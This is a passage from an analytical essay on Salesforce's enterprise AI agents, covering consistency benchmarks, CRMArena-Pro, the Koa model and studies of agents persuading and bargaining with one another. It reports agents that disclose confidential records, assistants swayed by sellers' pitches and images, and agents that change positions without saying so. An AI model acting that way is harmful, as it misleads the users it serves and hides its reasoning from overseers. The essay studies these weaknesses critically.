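The xLAM-2 models held up fairly well when tasks were repeated. On the airline tasks, the 70B model was slightly behind Claude on single attempts but ahead on pass^5. Some of the variation in such tests comes from the simulated customer, which is played by an LLM. Prabhakar and colleagues had that LLM draft four versions of each reply and pick the best. GPT-4o's average on the retail tasks then rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the 70B model's from 67.1% to 68.8%. xLAM's lead fell from 4.3 points to 1.8, which is about two of the 115 tasks.

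Newer models have not solved the problem. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 completed 87.62% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.82% every time. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 80.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the share completed every time rose less, from 70.8% to 75.2%.

### Savarese on "jagged" intelligence

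In 2025, Savarese focused his argument on consistency. "Currently, LLM intelligence is jagged," he told reporters the day before the xLAM-2 announcement, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said its performance was "extremely unstable" and that companies should not want to deploy it. Salesforce was already selling Agentforce. Later in May he told Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Wanted*, an edition of Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI, that agents were still a work in progress and that this was why Agentforce offered filters that can block certain actions.

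The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for models that master hard tasks but fail at easy ones. Savarese's example is a version of the riddle about a man who must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. In this version the boat holds all three, so one trip is enough. A ChatGPT model answered with the seven crossings that the traditional riddle requires.

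Savarese tends to treat jaggedness and inconsistency as the same fault, but they differ. *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, a post that Salesforce lists among his articles, measures jaggedness with 225 easy questions. A model that gets one of these questions wrong every time is jagged but consistent. Inconsistency is probably the worse fault in an agent, because a company can plan around an error that always occurs.

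Savarese calls his goal Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI), meaning business AI that is both capable and consistent. In *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*, he compares a "Prodigy", which does impressive work unpredictably, with a "Champion", which does it dependably. He told Goldman that EGI is far easier to define than human-level AI, but he didn't say how consistent a Champion must be. A company could set that standard as a minimum pass^k on its own tasks.

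In his January 2025 essay, *The Agentic AI Era*, Savarese had already set out what trust in agents requires. Agents must be accurate, stay within defined limits, and recognise when they need human help. They also need shared protocols for dealing with one another and protection against hijacking by attackers. Savarese wrote that his team was exploring ways to train agents to flag uncertainty instead of guessing.

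In the essay, Savarese also begins to answer the question about accountability that he left open in 2024. He argues that an identifiable person should be responsible for every consequential decision, perhaps in a new role such as "AI Operations Officer", and that companies should plan how to reverse mistakes and inform customers.

Savarese also wanted to move past the "simple notion" of a human in the loop to a "human-at-the-helm", a phrase he credits to his colleague Paula Goldman. Agents would do routine work alone, and people would keep control of high-stakes decisions. This was partly because he expected companies' agents to make thousands of decisions per second, too many for people to approve. The EGI essay states that oversight should vary with "context, confidence, and consequence". This principle combines the stakes from his 2023 essay with the confidence values from his 2024 remarks,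 though each company still has to decide which consequences are serious.

Savarese was less careful on 1 May 2025, when he defined EGI in *From Hype to Trust* as agents that deliver outcomes "without human intervention", with no exception for high-stakes work. In a later interview with Computer Weekly, he warned that an overconfident agent might "bypass humans", and proposed that agents assess their own confidence so that people can check the doubtful decisions. Like his 2024 confidence values, this would miss mistakes the agent is confident about. Repeated trials would be a better guide because they measure how often the agent succeeds.

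### CRMArena-Pro

Savarese argued in the May post that companies must test agents in realistic simulations before deploying them. He cited CRMArena, his group's benchmark of customer-service work, on which agents succeeded less than 65% of the time even with guidance. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar et al., 2025), which Savarese also co-authored, extended the benchmark to sales and price quotes later that month.

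The researchers filled two Salesforce test systems with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. About two-thirds of the CRM professionals who tried the systems found them realistic. The benchmark has 19 kinds of task, such as sending a service case to the right queue or spotting an invalid product combination in a quote. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for them.

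Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Its success rate fell from 54.1% in single-turn tasks to 35.1% in multi-turn ones for the business seller, and from 58.3% to 30.0% for the consumer seller. The paper's headline figures, about 58% for single-turn tasks and 35% for multi-turn ones, therefore come from different companies. GPT-4o fell from 26.7% to 19.7% for the business seller and from 29.2% to 18.3% for the consumer seller. Gemini was strongest at following set workflows, with single-turn success rates of 83.0% for the business seller and 90.0% for the consumer seller, but these dropped to 54.5% and 40.0% when it had to ask for details.

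Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine of them the model had not collected all the information it needed. Models that performed better also tended to ask more questions. These findings support Savarese's view that asking is part of doing the job well.

The nine models tested were all available in early 2025, and none was an xLAM model. The agents had only two functions, both for searching data, so they could give wrong answers but couldn't take harmful actions such as issuing a refund by mistake. CRMArena-Pro therefore can't measure how often an agent would do damage.

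The benchmark also tests whether agents protect confidential information. Some requests ask for another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules, which the agent should refuse to provide. With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 2.9% of the time. Adding an instruction to decline such requests raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate to 62.9% in single-turn tests and 47.9% in multi-turn tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose to only 24.2% and 21.3%. Gemini's success rate on ordinary customer questions also fell from 38.8% to 33.1% in the single-turn tests, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 8.5%.

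Even the best of these refusal rates would be unacceptable for real customer data. A company can avoid relying on refusals by limiting the search functions to records that the person asking is allowed to see, so that the agent never receives data it shouldn't reveal.

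## Specialised models and agents that bargain, 2026

In 2026 Savarese spoke less about single models and more about the systems around them. At a press conference on 25 March he said that agents had to improve in "consistency, accuracy, and trust" as they became more capable, according to CIO's *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026). He again called this goal Enterprise General Intelligence. Salesforce also announced AI Foundry, in which its researchers work with customers and universities to develop new AI capabilities and turn them into products. The company described it as a move from "model-level" to "system-level" AI, which focuses on how models, tools and agents work together across teams and companies.

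Part of the plan is to train agents in simulation. Savarese argued that agents' performance was "fundamentally saturating" although models kept growing, and that agents would have to learn from experience. Salesforce's simulator eVerse, unveiled in late 2025, gives them invented business cases to practise on, rewards good outcomes and penalises mistakes. "Saturating" was too strong, since newer models have kept improving even on consistency, as Claude did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on Claw-Eval. Practice in a simulator still makes sense, because mistakes made there, such as wrong refunds, don't affect real customers.

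AI Foundry also covers agents that deal with other companies' agents. Technical standards such as A2A (Agent2Agent) and MCP (Model Context Protocol) already let agents exchange messages and use outside tools. Savarese also wanted rules of conduct, so that negotiations would stay within safe and legal limits. Salesforce planned shared guardrails, decision logs and a common way to escalate problems. His team was working with the company's lawyers and ethics office on a legal framework for agents that negotiate.

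Salesforce (2026) lists a study by Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues among its papers for December's NeurIPS conference. The researchers found that automatically designed teams of agents used more computing power than a simple single agent but did no better. On a test that required dividing up the work, the automatically designed systems consistently failed, while those designed by people were almost perfect.

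### Koa

Salesforce launched Koa, a reasoning model for CRM work, on 15 September 2026. Savarese's group trained it with Nvidia's help, using fairly limited resources, according to LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026). The group started from Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model whose parameters other companies may download and adapt. Koa is meant for multi-step jobs, such as checking a customer's record, finding the relevant policy, updating the case and sending it to the right team.

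The training data consist of simulated workflows from 14 industries, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's chief platform and engineering officer, said the company used no customer data and drew on its 27 years of building CRM software (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*). Salesforce combined supervised fine-tuning, which it had also used for xLAM, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training favours the attempts that work.

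The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries four times to route a support case, and a program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

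+1, −1, −1, +1

Training then makes the steps in the first and fourth attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The model therefore learns only from tasks it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. These are the tasks that pull pass^k below the average success rate, so the method suits Savarese's aim of consistency.

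The method can't teach a model to ask for the customer's approval if the reward depends only on the final state of the record. The training conversations for xLAM-2 had the same gap.

Another paper on the NeurIPS list deals with overconfidence. Its method, Prospective Hindsight, has an agent predict whether it will succeed, and training gives extra weight to surprises such as confident failures. Salesforce reports that this improved both the agents' results and the accuracy of their predictions. Better predictions would make it more reliable to send low-confidence actions to a person, as Savarese proposed in 2024.

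Salesforce claims that Koa made three times fewer errors than "leading models" on CRM Bench, which covers tasks such as updating a sales opportunity and scheduling a follow-up. The benchmark is Salesforce's own, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*, and his report of the claim includes no rival model's name and no error rate. A third as many errors could mean 1% instead of 3%, or 20% instead of 60%, and a company would supervise an agent very differently at 1% than at 20%. Six organisations, including Formula 1 and UChicago Medicine, were due to pilot Koa before its general US release, planned for winter 2026.

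Koa and xLAM were both made by training an open model further on synthetic data, but Nordqvist's account of Koa's origins doesn't connect the two. It is unclear whether Salesforce still develops xLAM or uses it in products. The latest known generation dates from spring 2025, and AIM Research's *Jagged Intelligence Is What’s Wrong With Enterprise AI According to Salesforce* calls it xLAM V2. Salesforce has continued to research such models. Its NeurIPS list includes Cerebro, a language model for using business tools. One of Cerebro's developers, Akshara Prabhakar, is the first author of the paper that introduced xLAM-2, but that doesn't establish that Cerebro is an xLAM model.

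### Claudeforce and the case for specialised models

Three weeks before Koa's launch, Salesforce announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that uses a general model for similar work. It began with a plugin that lets salespeople work in Claude while Claude reads and updates their Salesforce records. It has 37 ready-made sales skills, such as preparing for meetings and reviewing deals in progress. Salesforce (2026) also made Claude the default model in its messaging product Slack and in parts of Agentforce. On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) and OpenAI announced ChatGPTforce, which gives ChatGPT similar access. It includes OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working after the conversation ends, much like the unprompted agents Savarese looked forward to in 2023.

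A model doesn't need special training in CRM work to act in a CRM system. Claudeforce is closer than xLAM to Savarese's original idea of a LAM, which was an LLM with tools and a goal.

Specialised models need some other advantage, such as lower cost. Savarese told Computer Weekly that companies should match the model to the job, and he proposed smaller, specialised models in response to worries about the expense of very large ones. Control may be another advantage, because Salesforce holds Koa's parameters and can retrain the model when it likes. Keeping data inside Salesforce's own systems is less of an advantage, since customers can also run Claude within what Salesforce calls its "Trust Boundary".

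The best argument for Koa would be that it makes fewer errors than Claude, but nobody outside Salesforce can tell whether Claude was among the models Koa beat. A customer could compare the pass^k of Koa and Claude on its own tasks.

Much of an agent's safety comes from controls outside the model, whichever model wins. Salesforce routes Claude's actions through its own platform so that the customer's business rules apply to them, and ChatGPTforce keeps the customer's existing permissions and approvals. But such rules cover only what somebody has thought to write down, so an agent with permission to offer discounts can strike a bad bargain without breaking any of them.

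### An assistant shops for a car

In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post published on 4 December 2026, Savarese and three colleagues returned to the car purchase from his 2023 essay. They imagine a buyer who asks an assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000. The assistant talks to three dealers' sales agents, reports that a Model 3 makes more sense than the car the buyer wanted, and asks whether to put down the deposit.

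The assistant in this story follows Savarese's 2023 rule because it asks the buyer before it pays. But a dealer's agent may already have changed the assistant's recommendation. The buyer's approval is then a weak check, because the buyer sees only the recommendation and not how the assistant arrived at it.

The post draws on three studies. One of them, *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measured how easily a seller's messages sway a model and whether pictures make the messages more persuasive. Of its 450 scenarios, 150 are commercial. In one of these, a model plays Tom, who likes Starbucks, while Jerry tries to win him over to a local café. Jerry's six messages come from a prepared set and don't adapt to Tom's replies.

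The researchers' score rewards persuasion that is early and strong. In one version, a model that first gives in at turn T, with agreement of A out of 5, scores

(A / 5) × 1 / log₂(T + 1)

A model that gives in at turn 3 with an agreement of 4 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one that never gives in scores 0. The table shows the commercial results for the six models.

| Model | Text only | Text and caption | Text and image |
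|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.402 | 0.469 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.330 | 0.442 | 0.540 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.372 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.246 |

Images made every model easier to persuade, raising the average score by about half. Venkit and colleagues report a smaller gain of about 17%. Their figure may come from a revised version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing?*, which judges persuasion by the model's function calls instead of its replies. That is the better test for an agent, because the buyer cares which car the assistant orders.

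Tom is a consumer, but a shopping assistant acts for someone else, so Qiu and colleagues also told three of the models to act as assistants and keep strictly to the user's stated preference. The advantage of images over text then vanished for GPT-4o (from 0.148 to −0.014) and almost vanished for Llama 4 Maverick (from 0.091 to 0.002), but fell only slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.135 to 0.109). When the assistants were allowed to depart from that preference for a better argument, some of the advantage returned for GPT-4o and Llama. A firm instruction is an easy defence that works for some models, but the assistant may then ignore a car its user would have preferred.

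### Bargaining over ten terms

Once the assistant has chosen a car, it has to agree on terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), which Savarese co-authored, a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms, including price, model, warranty, trade-in value and delivery date. Qwen3-235B played both sides, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

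Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. Its utility, or satisfaction with a contract, was the weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 was the worst contract within its permitted range and 1 was its ideal. In some runs, an agent also received a ranked summary of the other agent's priorities. A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a sedan would ask for something in return.

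| Who knows the other side's priorities | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | Qwen3 failed deals | DeepSeek-R1 buyer | DeepSeek-R1 seller | DeepSeek-R1 failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

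Venkit and colleagues highlight one of their weaker results, a rise in failed deals from 13% to 22% when only the seller was informed. It comes from 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3, and DeepSeek-R1 shows no such rise. The 13% is also uncertain, because only 5% of deals failed when neither side was informed in a companion experiment with Qwen3. The finding that informing the seller helped the buyer is better supported, with a gain of about 0.07 with either model.

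Informed agents soon described the other side's priorities fairly accurately, with buyers above 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, but the agents made poor use of what they knew. Qwen3 sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost nothing in return, since the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from deals in which the buyer gave way. The price depended much more on the first figure anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

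Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent write down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer, but the deals didn't become more efficient. In one exchange, both agents made reasonable offers but made no progress. The buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000.

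The post concludes that agreeable agents erode a company's margin. The experiment supports this only loosely, partly because its prompts encouraged agreement. Both agents were told that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, and the walk-away point was the worst contract in the permitted range. The seller had a minimum price but, unlike a real dealer, no costs to recover and no other customer waiting, so it had less reason to hold out for a good price.

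### Persuasion in networks

Agents also pass on what other agents tell them. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is the source of the post's 4,400 simulations. They cover every combination of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), five networks, 55 statements and two setups (one persuader or two opposing ones), each run twice. The networks copied the connections among 18 to 42 Twitter users. The statements concerned public policy, not products, and the agents could post, comment and like but had no tools.

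After each of ten rounds, every agent rated the statement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted the probabilities of the agent's possible answers into a score from 0 to 1. With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position. Only 22% to 52% did in the densest network, so the post's description of one persuader shifting "entire networks" is an exaggeration.

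The post also describes agents that, once persuaded, spread the persuader's argument on their own. In the paper, these relayed messages had an effect mainly in the runs with two opposing persuaders, and it was usually much smaller than the effect of hearing a persuader directly. With one persuader, neither relayed nor direct messages consistently predicted how an agent's score would change.

With two opposing persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. Average scores ended near the opinion the model gave when asked without any context. If the same holds for shopping, an assistant given two equally good pitches may follow its model's existing leanings, which neither the buyer nor the dealers chose.

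Venkit and colleagues warn that these shifts happen silently, since agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages. That figure counts only outright reversals. Agents softened an earlier position in another 12.4% of messages, so a careful reader of the logs would notice some sign of the shifts. The post's advice to record what each agent has seen as well as what it writes is still good, because much of the change would not show in the messages alone.

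### Savarese's questions about agents that deal with each other

In 2024 Savarese asked how agents should reach consensus and resolve disputes, how much risk they should take, and how people could scrutinise and account for their decisions. The studies are most informative about scrutiny. The network results suggest that people reviewing an agent's exchange with another agent afterwards, as he had hoped they would, need to see the pitches, pictures and relayed messages that reached it. AI Foundry's planned decision logs would be much more useful if they included this material.

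The results on consensus and disputes mostly show methods that don't work well. An argument between two agents can leave a third wavering, and when two agents haggle, the first number mentioned can influence the price too much. No study tested a better procedure, such as a neutral mediator or sealed offers.

Simulations are good at finding such weaknesses because researchers can rerun the same purchase and change one thing at a time. They can't show how often a dealer's agent will be fooled in practice or how much that will cost. The models in these studies all date from 2024 or 2025. The negotiations had one dealer instead of three, and no study combined persuasion, pictures and bargaining in a single purchase, as the post's story does. The natural next test would be a pilot with real customers, a spending limit and a person who approves each deal.

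Questions of risk and accountability remain open. Savarese proposed in 2025 that an identifiable person answer for every consequential decision, but a sale between two companies' agents would have one such person on each side. The proposal doesn't settle who would pay for the lost deposit if a dealer's agent persuaded an assistant to choose the wrong car.
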